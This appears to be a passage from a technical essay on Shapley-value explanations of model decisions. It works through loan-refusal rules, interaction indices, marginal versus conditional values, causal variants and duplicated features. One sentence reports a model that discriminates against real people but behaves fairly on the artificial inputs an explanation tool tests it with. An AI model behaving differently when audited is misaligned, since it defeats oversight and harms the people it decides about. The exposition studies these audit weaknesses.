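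- **AND rule.** The same 30 people again contribute 0.15 to each fault. Compared with the 30 who have only a short history, the applicant differs only in debt, so debt gets all the credit. Compared with the 20 who have only high debt, the history gets it all. The totals are 0.45 for debt and 0.35 for history.

Under the AND rule, debt gets more credit than history only because fewer people in the population have high debt, while under the OR rule they get equal credit no matter how common each fault is.

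A low score doesn't show that a feature was unnecessary. If about 87 percent of the population had each fault, the AND rule would also give each fault a score of 1/8, even though repairing either one would reverse the decision. You can't interpret the score without knowing how common refusals are.

*Explaining a simple OR function*, a demonstration in the SHAP software's documentation, shows how much the scores depend on the reference. It simulates a shipwreck in which all women and children survive and all men die. A boy survives because he is young. When the reference is all passengers, his youth gets 0.385 and his sex gets −0.145, even though he would have survived whatever his sex. The scores are 1 and 0 when the reference is only people who died, and 0.14 and −0.14 when it is only survivors. When the reference is young women, a man's age and sex each get −0.5 for his death. A young woman's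 age and sex both get 0 because she does not differ from the reference, although either was enough to save her.

Depending on the population, the only feature that mattered can even get a Shapley value of zero. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, describe a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. Whenever the first input is 1, the output is 1. When the first input is 0, one version of the model gives −0.5 if the second input is 0 and 1.5 if it is 1. Suppose both inputs are 1. The first input alone fixes the output, whatever the second is. Yet if all four input combinations are equally likely in the population, the first input gets a Shapley value of 0 and the second gets 0.25. The first input raises the average output by 0.25 if it is added before the second and lowers it by 0.25 if it is added after, so its effects cancel.

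Marques-Silva and colleagues blame the coalition value for this, not Shapley's formula. They propose giving a coalition S the value 1 if its features guarantee the prediction whatever the other features are, and 0 otherwise. In their example, the first input then gets all the credit. But the new value does not distinguish the bank's two rules. For an applicant with both faults, the coalition values are the same as those computed with a faultless reference, so every score is 1/2 again.

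### Three or more faults

If an applicant has n faults and each is enough for refusal, each fault gets a Shapley value of 1/n relative to a faultless applicant, because each comes first in 1/n of the orders in which the faults can be added. With ten such faults, each gets 0.1, although each is still enough for refusal and would have got 1 had it been the only fault. Each fault would also get 1/n if refusal required all n faults (an AND rule), because each comes last in 1/n of the orders.

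Suppose instead that the bank refuses anyone with at least two of three faults, and the applicant has all three. If the faults are added one at a time, the second triggers the refusal. Each fault comes second in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3 of the credit. The applicant would have to fix two faults, no matter which, to get a loan.

Scores are unequal when the faults play different roles. Suppose the bank refuses anyone who has fault A, or who has both B and C. Fault A triggers the refusal in the orders ABC, ACB, BAC and CAB, C triggers it in BCA, and B triggers it in CBA. The scores are therefore 2/3 for A and 1/6 each for B and C. Additivity matters here, because the method that splits the gap equally among all non-null features would give 1/3 to each. Splitting the credit equally between the two routes to refusal also seems fair, but would give 1/2 to A and 1/4 each to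 B and C.

The table below compares rules for an applicant who has every fault each rule mentions. In the fair-coin population, each fault is present with probability 1/2, independently of the others.

| The bank refuses anyone with | Scores against a faultless person | Scores against a fair-coin population | Fewest repairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 1/2 each | 1/8 each | 2 |
| A and B | 1/2 each | 3/8 each | 1 |
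| At least one of three | 1/3 each | 1/24 each | 3 |
| At least two of three | 1/3 each | 1/6 each | 2 |
| All three | 1/3 each | 7/24 each | 1 |
| A or (B and C) | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 5/24, 1/12, 1/12 | 2 |
| A and (B or C) | 2/3, 1/6, 1/6 | 11/24, 1/12, 1/12 | 1 |

The last two rules give the same scores when the person is compared with a faultless one, even though fault A is sufficient but unnecessary under "A or (B and C)" and necessary but insufficient under "A and (B or C)". If you swap every "and" in such a rule with "or" and vice versa, the fault that triggers refusal in any given order is the one that triggered it in the reverse order under the original rule. For example, C triggers refusal in the order BCA under "A or (B and C)", and in the order ACB under "A and (B or C)". Shapley values average over all orders, so each fault gets the same score under both rules.

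### The interaction index

One can recover the difference between OR and AND by looking at features in pairs. For two features, the *interaction index* is

I(A, B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(neither)

The interaction index is the effect of adding A when B is present minus the effect of adding A when B is absent. With a faultless person as the baseline, it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 under the OR rule and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = +1 under the AND rule. A negative index means that the features can substitute for each other, and a positive one means that they work better together. In the fair-coin population, the index is −1/4 under the OR rule and +1/4 under the AND rule.

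The interaction index also explains why the Shapley values are the same under both rules. Under the OR rule, each fault contributes 1 alone, and the interaction of −1 corrects for counting the same refusal twice. Under the AND rule, each fault contributes 0 alone, and the interaction contributes 1. Shapley values split the interaction equally, giving each fault 1 − 1/2 under OR and 0 + 1/2 under AND. Štrumbelj and Kononenko justify the equal split by arguing that the interaction would not exist without both features. *Quantifying redundancies and synergies with measures of inequality* (2024) describes a two-feature Shapley value as the feature's unique contribution plus half of the pair's redundancy and half of their synergy. The interaction index is synergy minus redundancy, so its sign shows which is larger, whereas the Shapley value adds them together.

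With more than two features, the interaction between a pair can depend on which other features are present. The *Shapley interaction index* is a weighted average of the pair's interaction over all possible sets of the other features. When an input with three faults is compared with a faultless reference, each pair of faults has an index of −1/2 if any one fault is enough for refusal, and +1/2 if all three are necessary.

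The two-of-three rule is more awkward because every pair scores 0, as if there were no interaction, as Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019) point out in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*. A pair counts as +1 when the third fault is absent, because its members are jointly sufficient, and as −1 when the third fault is present, because either member is then enough. These average to 0. A score that rose by 1/3 for each fault would have the same Shapley values and pairwise zeros. The three-way interaction distinguishes the two, since it is −2 for the two-of-three rule and 0 for the additive score. Dhamdhere and colleagues also find the −2 unintuitive.

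Their own index requires the scores for single features and pairs to add up to the gap. Under the two-of-three rule, single faults get 0 and each pair gets 1/3, which seems more sensible. But their formulas give the same scores when all three faults are necessary, so someone with only these scores couldn't tell whether the applicant needed one repair or two.

Reporting interactions also requires many more numbers. Ten features have 45 pairs and 100 have 4,950, and the number of subsets doubles with each added feature. A denial notice that lists about four reasons has no room for all these numbers, though a lender could say in one sentence that either of two faults would have been enough for denial.

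Negative interactions occur in practice. Dhamdhere and colleagues applied their index to a model that predicts house prices and found that most of the influential pairs of features were substitutes. They suspect this is because the features are correlated. If so, we can't tell from a negative index whether the redundancy comes from the rule or from the data.

### Fair division and evidence about causes

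Shapley values are easiest to justify when people have to divide something. Suppose two companies each release enough pollution to ruin a farm, and a court must make them pay for the loss once. If the court charged only those whose pollution was necessary, neither company would pay. If it charged both for the full loss, the farmer would be paid twice. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the companies can be counted, so each pays half. This is fair because there is no reason to put one company ahead of the other. *Overdetermined Causation Cases, Contribution and the Shapley Value* (Ferey and Dehez, 2016) uses Shapley values in this way to assess each wrongdoer's causal contribution.

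Courts may still have reasons to charge the companies different amounts. *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), also by Ferey and Dehez, discusses an influential summary of American law in which damages are apportioned first by causation and then by responsibility. The article shows that a weighted Shapley value corresponds to this two-step process. Researchers have also used Shapley values to distribute blame in structural models of causation, according to *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026).

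A loan applicant usually wants to know what led to the refusal or what would have prevented it, not how to divide credit for it. A fair split between debt and credit history is not evidence about either question, and there is no need to be fair to features, which have no claims against each other. Averaging over orders is reasonable when no order has priority, but in the staged review the bank checked the debt first.

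Kumar and colleagues make a related objection. Each change that goes into a Shapley value measures a specific comparison, such as the difference the debt makes to someone who already has a short history. People usually find some of these comparisons more relevant than others, so an average of them all may not be a sensible summary. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with a case from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. If it has both mutations, neither is necessary but the temperature is, so Lipton thinks the temperature better explains why this beetle differs from one with normal wings.

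Leaving I(A, B) aside, ordinary Shapley values rank these causes as Lipton would. The beetle's rule has the form "A and (B or C)", so the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6. But if the rule were "A or (B and C)", A would also get 2/3, even though it would be sufficient but unnecessary. So although the ranking is right here, we can't infer from it that the temperature was necessary.

The axioms also cannot supply information that the coalition values leave out. Doron-Arad and Mossel consider someone who can produce a piece of work in several ways, such as a programmer who can use an existing library or write the code from scratch. They ask whether credit should depend only on the method used or also on the alternatives. They prove that if credit satisfies Shapley's four axioms, it depends only on the coalition values for the method used. They note that those values can still be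 defined to take the alternatives into account. Facts about how the bank reached its decision can therefore affect the credit only if the coalition values already reflect them.

Their main result is that a division of credit can be fair by Shapley's standards and still create bad incentives. Suppose the programmer could either work alone to produce something of little value or produce something much better that relies entirely on another person's work. The axioms give the programmer all the credit for the worse product and none for the better one, so the programmer gets more credit by choosing the worse one.

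A proposition in Lei You's *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) makes a similar point about two AI models that respond identically to every input. A system scores 1 if it contains at least one of them and 0 if it contains neither. These are the coalition values of the OR rule, so each model has a Shapley value of 1/2, but an operator could remove either one without losing anything. The paper instead proposes a uniqueness score, which measures how much of a model's behavior no weighted mixture of the other models can reproduce. Both models have a uniqueness score of 0.

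The paper also simulates a group containing a dominant model, a clone of it and a specialist. The clone gets a high Shapley value and a uniqueness score near zero, while the specialist gets a low Shapley value and the highest uniqueness score.

The proposition proves that a player with a positive Shapley value may be entirely replaceable, but not that 1/2 is the wrong share of a reward. The paper accepts that Shapley values are well suited to sharing rewards. The redundancy is easy to see in the coalition values, which give an interaction index of −1, but averaging hides it. The players here are also whole models that behave identically, whereas features can be redundant without being similar. High debt and a short credit history can each be enough for a refusal, yet a measure of similarity would not necessarily find them redundant.

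The uniqueness score shares a weakness with the but-for test. The two identical models each score 0 because the system still works without either one as long as the other stays, but an operator who deleted both because of those scores would have no working system left.

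## How correlated features share credit

The calculations in the previous section used independent features, for which it doesn't matter whether a method looks at the known features before filling in the absent ones. Real features are often correlated, and then two versions of the Shapley value disagree. *Marginal Shapley values* fill in absent features from the whole population, whatever the known features are. *Conditional Shapley values* fill them in only from cases that match the known features. (Some researchers call the marginal version "interventional" or "off-manifold" and the conditional version "observational" or "on-manifold".)

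### An unused copy

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) compares the two versions on a model that has two inputs, x1 and x2, each 0 or 1, and outputs x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and each value occurs half the time. This closely resembles the case of the bank that stores a debt ratio in two columns and uses only one.

Take a case where both inputs are 1. The output is 1 and the average output is 1/2, so there is 1/2 to divide. The coalition values are:

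| Known features | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when x2 alone is known. The marginal version sets x2 to 1 and draws x1 from the whole population, where it is 1 half the time, so the average output is 1/2. The conditional version draws x1 only from cases where x2 is 1, and x1 is also 1 in all of those cases, so the output is 1.

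In the marginal version, x1 raises the output by 1/2 whether it comes first or second, and x2 never changes it, so their Shapley values are 1/2 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first raises the output by 1/2 and the other adds nothing. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/4.

The conditional column matches the pattern of an OR rule, since knowing either feature is enough to determine the output. But the model's rule has no redundancy, because changing x1 alone would change the output. Conditional values can make redundancy in the data look like redundancy in the rule, and someone who sees two equal scores can't tell which kind of redundancy produced them.

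### Partial correlation

Most correlated features are not exact copies. Suppose x1 and x2 are both normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is r. On one input, both equal 1. The model still outputs x1, so its output is 1. Its average output is 0, so the total credit to divide between the features is 1.

Knowing x1 fixes the output at 1. If you know only that x2 is 1, the conditional version averages x1 over cases with that value of x2, and for normal features like these the average is r. This gives two orders to work through:

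- If x1 comes first, it adds 1 and x2 adds 0.
- If x2 comes first, it adds r, and x1 adds the remaining 1 − r.

The conditional Shapley value of x1 is the average of 1 and 1 − r, which is 1 − r/2. The value of x2 is the average of 0 and r, which is r/2. The marginal Shapley values of x1 and x2 are 1 and 0 whatever the correlation is.

With a correlation of 0.5, the conditional values are 0.75 and 0.25. At 0.9 they are 0.55 and 0.45, and at 1 the features are copies again and split the credit equally. A correlation of −0.5 gives 1.25 and −0.25. The unused feature gets negative credit because a high x2 would lead you to expect a low x1.

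### The barometer

A barometer falls before a storm but does not cause it, since low air pressure causes both. The reading is good evidence that a storm is coming, but pushing the needle down by hand would not cause one.

Suppose a model forecasts storms from an accurate pressure measurement and ignores the reading of an old barometer that is also in the data. The barometer is like the unused copy. Conditional values give it credit because its reading helps you guess the forecast, while marginal values give it none because changing the reading doesn't change the forecast.

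If the model does read the barometer, pushing the needle down would change the forecast but not the weather. To avoid confusing these two effects, Janzing and colleagues separate the real features of a case from the numbers someone feeds into the model. Similarly, an entry in a bank's file can cause a loan refusal without making the applicant more likely to default.

### Should an unused feature get credit?

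Janzing and colleagues think it should not. They argue that an explanation of a model should treat its inputs as the causes and its output as the effect. To test a cause, you set its value yourself, which breaks its connection with the other inputs and leaves them distributed as before. The average output is then exactly the marginal coalition value. This argument doesn't require knowing how the features influence each other in the world. The original SHAP proposal defined its values conditionally and used marginal ones as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues believe the marginal values were the right quantity, and they warned against attempts to "improve" the approximation.

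*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) shows how large the credit for an unused feature can be. The model in its example squares one feature and ignores the other. In nearly all of the data, the squared feature is 1 or 2, so the average output is about 2.5. In one rare case, both features are 5 and the output is 25. The value 5 occurs nowhere else, so either feature identifies the case, and conditional values give the ignored feature half of the 22.5 gap between this output and the average.

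When every value in a dataset is unique, as is common with precise measurements, conditioning on exact matches in the training data gives all features equal credit, whatever the model does. Treating nearby values as matches helps, but someone has to choose how close they must be, and Sundararajan and Najmi found that this choice changed the attributions. They also trained a model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten features, and the other seven still got conditional credit. An auditor who saw credit for a feature the model was supposed to ignore could wrongly conclude that the model was using it.

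The opposing case starts from the fact that real features are rarely independent. Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, want the coalition value to represent the output you would expect from the model if you knew only the features in the coalition. The conditional average estimates that output with the least squared error. Calculating marginal values involves combining features from different cases, and some of the combinations are impossible. In census data, for example, a marital status of "never married" can be paired with the relationship "husband", as Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) point out in *Asymmetric Shapley values*.

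A model's output for an impossible person may be close to arbitrary, because its training did not constrain it. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) tested how much this matters, using a model that detects outliers. Each case had 20 features. In normal cases, all 20 were noisy readings of the same hidden value, while in outliers the first five were readings of the opposite value. A correct explanation should give those five the most credit. Marginal values failed to do this for a quarter of the outliers at very low noise and for two-thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. The marginal calculation mixed readings from different cases, which created new outliers.

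Giving unused features no credit can also hide a proxy. If a model can work out someone's sex from other features, removing sex from its formula can leave its decisions unchanged. Frye and colleagues trained a neural network to predict from census data whether people earned more than $50,000, then trained it further with a penalty for depending on sex. The new model made the same predictions as the first for 98.5 percent of the data. The marginal value of sex, averaged over the data, fell to zero, while the conditional values were similar for both models. Kumar and colleagues describe a more deliberate version, in which a model discriminates against real people but behaves fairly on the artificial inputs that a popular SHAP algorithm uses to test it.

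Conditional values can give credit to a feature like sex even if the model never reads it. Sundararajan and Najmi treat this credit as a false alarm, while Frye and colleagues think it can reveal discrimination. The presence or absence of credit proves little about discrimination. If a model uses only income, sex still gets conditional credit wherever men and women have different incomes, and someone has to judge whether using income is acceptable. An auditor who relied on marginal values might never consider that question, because those values would give sex no credit.

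Some experiments in this debate also measure accuracy against a standard that already favors one version. Janzing and colleagues tested marginal and conditional values on linear models, and marginal values came closer to the correct attributions. But they defined the correct attribution as a feature's weight times its distance from the average, which is the formula for marginal values in a linear model. Aas and colleagues report that their method is more accurate than the usual one, but they measure accuracy against conditional values.

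Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on what the explanation is for, and give one example on each side. The first is a model of loan defaults trained on data from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and replaced up to ten of them with their averages, one at a time. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the marginal ranking. The design almost guarantees this, since in a model of this kind a feature's marginal value is exactly how much the score changes when you set that feature to its average. But the example does illustrate why an applicant would not want advice to change something the model never reads.

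The second example is a search for genes that affect how leukemia cells respond to drugs. Chen and colleagues used real measurements of 1,000 genes and simulated a response that depended on 40 of them. Here the conditional ranking found more of the 40. A researcher running such a search cares about the biology, not about which genes one particular model used.

*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still calls the choice between the two versions a source of controversy. But Chen and colleagues' answer seems right for most purposes, and it favors marginal values for an applicant who asks what the bank's model did.

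### Weights that the data leave open

Marginal values have another problem when features are copies of each other. Suppose a model outputs w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2, where w can be any number. If x1 and x2 are always equal, the output is x1 for any w, so every w fits the data equally well.

Marginal credit nevertheless follows w. In the coin example, where both inputs are 1 and average 1/2, the marginal values are w/2 for x1 and (1 − w)/2 for x2:

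| w | Marginal value of x1 | Marginal value of x2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 3/2 | −1 |

Conditional values are 1/4 each in every row. Frye and colleagues note that any two models with the same outputs on the data have the same conditional values, because the calculation evaluates the models only on the data. Marginal values describe each model accurately, but two banks whose models produce identical decisions for every possible applicant could send the same applicant different explanations.

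The training method usually determines w. Many methods add a penalty for large weights, and two common penalties treat copies differently. *Ridge* regression penalizes the sum of the squared weights, here w² + (1 − w)². This sum is 1 if one feature has all the weight and falls to its minimum of 1/2 if they share it equally. Ridge therefore splits the weight evenly, which makes the marginal values equal too.

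The *lasso* penalizes the sum of the absolute weights. If two identical features have weights w and 1 − w, this sum is 1 for any w between 0 and 1, so the penalty is the same for every split. The split then depends on the algorithm. An algorithm that starts with both weights at zero and adjusts them one at a time will give all the weight to whichever column it reaches first, so the order of the columns determines which feature gets the credit. When the features are only approximate copies, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the others.

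Units also affect how credit is divided. In the bank's two debt columns, the percentages are 100 times larger than the decimals, so they need only a hundredth of the weight to have the same effect. Without rescaling, ridge gives the percentage column about 99.99 percent of the credit, and the lasso gives it all the credit. Analysts usually rescale features before training, partly for this reason.

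In Chen and colleagues' gene experiment, the lasso penalty made the model use only a few genes from each correlated group, so the marginal values of the others were zero. When they switched to the *elastic net*, which combines the two penalties, the model spread weight across correlated genes, so the marginal values spread credit across them too. You can therefore share credit among similar features by changing either the attribution method or the model.

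### Putting causes before their effects

Neither version distinguishes a barometer from a feature that influences the one the model uses. *Causal Shapley Values* (Heskes, Claassen and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of such an influence, in which the season affects the temperature and a model predicts bike rentals from the temperature alone. It seems reasonable to say that summer is part of why the prediction is high, even though the season isn't an input to the model.

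Suppose season and temperature are both scores with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, their correlation is 0.6, and both equal 1 today. If the prediction equals the temperature, the earlier formula gives conditional values of 0.3 for the season and 0.7 for the temperature. The marginal values are 0 for the season and 1 for the temperature.

*Asymmetric Shapley values*, which Frye and colleagues introduced in the paper of that name, drop the symmetry axiom and keep the others. You calculate them like conditional values, but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. In the bike example this leaves one order, in which the season comes first and adds 0.6, and the temperature adds the remaining 0.4.

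Frye and colleagues argue against symmetry on the grounds that if one feature completely determines another, you may want to give the first all the credit. Oddly, if the season and the temperature had a correlation of 1, the season would then get a credit of 1 and the temperature would get 0, even though the model uses only the temperature.

When Frye and colleagues applied the method to census data, they placed age, sex, native country and race before features such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, because it helps predict several of the later features. They reversed this kind of order for a simulated college where men and women applied to different departments at different rates, placing department before gender to see whether gender still mattered once the department was known. Gender's value was zero when admission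 depended only on test scores and department, and positive when men also benefited from referrals that the data did not record, though the overall admission rates in the two simulations were nearly the same.

The method can also concentrate credit that would otherwise be spread over redundant measurements. Frye and colleagues trained a model to recognize epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps. Ordinary Shapley values spread the credit across the whole second. When the method required earlier steps to come first, the values fell by a factor of about 100 after the first 25 steps, because the rest of the recording added little new information.

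Heskes and colleagues object that asymmetric values can change abruptly because of a causal link that has no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent fair coins is heads. When its output is 1, each coin gets 1/4. If you add a causal link from the first coin to the second with zero influence, the asymmetric values become 0 for the first coin and 1/2 for the second.

Their own *causal Shapley values* keep every order and change the coalition value instead. To treat a feature as known, you imagine setting it in the real world and letting its effects follow. Setting the season to summer raises the expected temperature to 0.6, so the season adds 0.6 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. Its value is the average, 0.3, and the temperature's is 0.7. These match the conditional values because the influence runs from the season to the temperature. But setting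 the barometer by hand wouldn't change the air pressure, so the barometer gets 0.

Causal and asymmetric values agree about the barometer, because pressure comes first in the only permitted order and the barometer then adds nothing. They differ when a hidden third factor causes both features. Neither feature then has to come first, so asymmetric values average over both orders and give the unused feature 0.3, as conditional values do. Causal values give it 0, because setting it would not change the feature the model reads.

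Heskes and colleagues tried the methods on bike rentals in Washington, D.C., using a model that took weather and date as inputs. They compared October 10 and December 3, 2012. On both days the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius, which is cool for October and warm for December, and the model predicted a little over 6,000 rentals. Marginal values gave almost the same explanation for both days, based mainly on temperature. Asymmetric values gave most of the credit to the season, and causal values divided it between season and temperature. Heskes and colleagues find the causal explanation the most natural, but they did not ask any users.

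*cc-Shapley* (2026), by Martin and Haufe, addresses a different problem, which arises when two causes share an effect. Suppose a patient eats breakfast before a blood glucose test for diabetes. Both breakfast and diabetes raise glucose. If you know the patient's glucose is high, learning that they ate a lot of carbohydrates makes diabetes less likely, because breakfast explains the reading. Shapley values that condition on glucose therefore make a large breakfast look protective against diabetes.

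To prevent this, Martin and Haufe observe the feature they are scoring but imagine setting the features already known. You would learn nothing about what caused a patient's glucose level by setting it, so breakfast gets no credit. They also explain the outcome itself, such as whether the patient has diabetes, rather than a particular model's prediction of it.

In the bike example, suppose that actual rentals equal the temperature score. Observing the season first adds 0.6, but observing it after the temperature adds nothing, so its value is the average, 0.3. Observing the temperature first adds 1. Observing it after the season adds only 0.4, because rentals are already expected to be 0.6, so the temperature's value is 0.7.

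In the barometer example, suppose the storm's severity equals the pressure score, again with a correlation of 0.6 and both scores at 1. The barometer still gets 0.3, because observing it first is informative. Pressure gets 1, because setting the barometer by hand gives no information about pressure, so pressure still adds the full 1. The credits add up to 1.3, but the gap is only 1, so cc-Shapley values don't always satisfy efficiency.

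| Method | Season (unused), temperature | Barometer (unused), pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| Conditional | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 0.7 |
| Asymmetric | 0.6, 0.4 | 0, 1 |
| Causal | 0.3, 0.7 | 0, 1 |
| cc-Shapley | 0.3, 0.7 | 0.3, 1 |

Martin and Haufe tested their method on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems. They compared a feature's importance on its own with its importance once a second feature was known. When the second feature was mainly a common effect of other variables, observing it often changed the first feature's importance considerably, while setting its value did not. In a simulated diabetes dataset, ordinary Shapley values implied that a high body mass index lowered the risk of diabetes, and cc-Shapley values reversed this. On real measurements of eight proteins, cc-Shapley values stayed closer to each protein's individual association with the target. This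 result is weaker evidence because no one knows the correct attributions for the proteins.

All three methods need causal information that the data alone usually can't supply. *shapr* (2025) describes software that calculates asymmetric and causal Shapley values, but the user must provide at least a partial causal order. For causal values, the user must also say which groups of features have hidden common causes. Martin and Haufe assume a complete causal diagram with no hidden common causes, and their method fits two models for every combination of a feature and a set of known features.

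A bank would find some of this information hard to provide. A short credit history might push someone into expensive loans and so raise their debt, or a third factor such as age might affect both. The credit for each fault would depend on which explanation the bank chose. The causal order of the features is also separate from the order in which a staged review checks them, which matters for preemption.

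## What happens when one factor is recorded as several features

A bank may record one fact in several columns, as in the earlier example of a file that holds the debt-to-income ratio both as a decimal and as a percentage. Anyone calculating Shapley values then has to decide whether to count the ratio as one player or two. The choice affects how much credit the ratio and the other features each receive.

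### Copying a feature under OR and AND rules

Let A be the short history and B the high debt, and compare an applicant who has both with one who has neither. Each fault gets a credit of 1/2 under either rule. Suppose the bank adds a second debt column, C, and treats the debt as too high if either column is over the limit. The two columns always agree, so no applicant's result changes.

Under the OR rule, any one of three features is now enough for refusal, and each gets 1/3, which raises debt's total share from 1/2 to 2/3. The AND rule becomes "A and (B or C)", which gives 2/3 to the history and 1/6 to each debt column, as in the earlier table. Debt's total share under this rule falls from 1/2 to 1/3.

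Debt takes effect as soon as the first of its columns is added, so having more columns makes it more likely to take effect before the history. With k debt columns, at least one comes before the history in k/(k+1) of the orders. More columns therefore raise debt's credit under the OR rule, where the first fault added triggers the refusal, and lower it under the AND rule, where the last one does.

| Debt columns | Debt's total under the OR rule | Debt's total under the AND rule |
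|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 9/10 | 1/10 |

Kumar and colleagues give general formulas for the case where knowing either copy is as good as knowing both, which is always true of conditional Shapley values. Their formulas imply that adding one copy changes the factor's total by −1/6 times the interaction index. The index is −1 under the OR rule, so the total rises by 1/6, and +1 under the AND rule, so it falls by 1/6. If the two factors don't interact, the total stays the same.

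Marginal values also depend on how the bank combines the copies. If it treats debt as too high only when both columns are over the limit, debt takes effect only once its second column is added. Its total then falls to 1/3 under the OR rule and rises to 2/3 under the AND rule, reversing the earlier results. Real applicants would get the same decision from either version, because their two debt columns always agree.

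Kumar and colleagues point out that this could change the result of a fairness audit. Suppose B is a sensitive feature such as sex, and C is a harmless-looking feature that matches it perfectly. An auditor who counts both as players will get a different score for B than one who counts only B, even though the model behaves identically on all the data.

### Dilution

Splitting a factor across several features can hide it even when its total contribution doesn't change. Suppose a risk score is a sum of contributions, and debt contributes 0.6, split equally among six columns. Each debt column contributes 0.1, so a short credit history that contributes 0.25 through a single column ranks above all six. If three other features contribute 0.2, 0.15 and 0.12, a denial notice that lists the top four reasons will not mention debt, although debt contributed more than twice as much as any other factor.

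Aas and colleagues warn of the same problem with a list of the ten most important features, since every feature in a large, highly correlated set might be left off. The way a model is trained can also cause dilution. *Ultra-marginal Feature Importance* (2022) notes that a random forest, which combines many decision trees, may use two copies of a feature equally often and so divide the importance equally between them.

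The simplest remedy is to add the scores together. *Explanation of Machine Learning Models Using Shapley Additive Explanation* (2021), which uses hospital data, does this for related measurements such as weight, height and body mass index. Deleting the extra columns would mean retraining the model, perhaps with some loss of accuracy. Adding the six debt scores gives 0.6 again, which puts debt back at the top of the list. But adding the scores doesn't correct changes in a factor's total. Under the OR rule, the two debt columns still add up to 2/3.

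### Scoring columns as a group

To fix the total, you have to group the columns before calculating Shapley values. *groupShapley* (2021) calculates them for groups of features, so all the debt columns join a coalition together. Debt and history are then two players again and get 1/2 each under both rules, however many columns there are and however the bank combines them. Grouping also reduces the computation, since five groups have 32 coalitions while thirty separate features have more than a billion.

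*Owen values*, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen, keep a separate score for each column but average only over orders in which the members of a group come one after another. Grouping the two debt columns leaves the orders ABC, ACB, BCA and CBA. The history gets 1/2 and each debt column gets 1/4, under both the OR and the AND rule. If B and C are instead different faults that cause a refusal only together, grouping them also splits the credit equally between the two routes to refusal, which ordinary Shapley values did not do. A factor's total stays the same however many columns record it, but each column's share still shrinks as columns are added. Six debt columns would get 1/12 each, so a notice should still report the group.

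The difficulty with both methods is choosing the groups. Aas and colleagues suggest clustering features by how strongly they depend on each other, with a distance of 0 between perfectly correlated features and 1 between independent ones. This would correctly join the two versions of the debt ratio. But features can be correlated without measuring the same factor. Young applicants might tend to have both low incomes and short histories, but would still have to fix each problem separately.

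Grouping separate faults also reduces their combined credit under an OR rule. If any one of three faults is enough for refusal, grouping two of them reduces the pair's credit from 2/3 to 1/2. A lender could therefore play down certain reasons by grouping them, so it would be sensible to ask lenders to justify their groupings.

### Taking the largest or smallest contribution

Other methods leave the columns separate and replace the average. *Marginal Contribution Feature Importance* (Catav, Ernst and colleagues, 2020) scores a feature by the largest contribution it makes to any set of the other features. A copy adds nothing to a set that already contains the original, which lowers its average contribution but not its maximum, so every copy keeps the original's full score.

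In one example, three features are each decided by a fair coin flip, and the target is 1 if the first feature is 1 and at least one of the other two is. A coalition's value is the number of bits of information its features give about the target. The Shapley values are 0.65 for the first feature and 0.15 for each of the others. If the data contain three extra copies of the first feature, each of its four columns gets 0.15 and the other two features rise to 0.18, so the most important feature now ranks last. The most that a feature adds to any coalition is 0.75 for the first feature and 0.25 for each of the others, with or without the copies.

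Catav and colleagues also tried this on real data, ranking 50 genes by how much they helped to distinguish four subtypes of breast cancer in 571 patients. They then added three copies of the top-ranked gene. This lowered the gene's rank by Shapley value and moved the third-ranked gene to first place, while the top five genes by largest contribution stayed the same. Ranking by largest contribution was also better than ranking by Shapley value at placing genes already known to be related to breast cancer near the top. However, scoring each gene on its own did about as well on both tests. That method fails when features matter only in combination, but this was apparently not the case for these genes.

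Finding the largest contribution takes a lot of computation when there are many features, and checking only a sample of sets can underestimate it. The scores also don't add up to the gap. Catav and colleagues designed the method for scientists studying a disease, who would want to know about every gene that carries the relevant information. They treat explaining a credit denial to an applicant as a different problem, since the applicant wants to understand one decision by one model.

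*MinShap* (Zheng and Raskutti, 2026) goes to the opposite extreme and uses each feature's smallest contribution, in order to select features for a model and discard any that add nothing to the rest. In one example, a first feature influences a second, the second influences a third, and only the third directly affects the outcome. The Shapley values are 1/3, 5/6 and 11/6. The smallest contributions are 0, 0 and 1, which correctly implies that only the third feature is needed.

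With exact copies, though, each copy's smallest contribution is 0, because it adds nothing when the other is present. As with the uniqueness score described earlier, discarding every feature that scored 0 would remove both copies.

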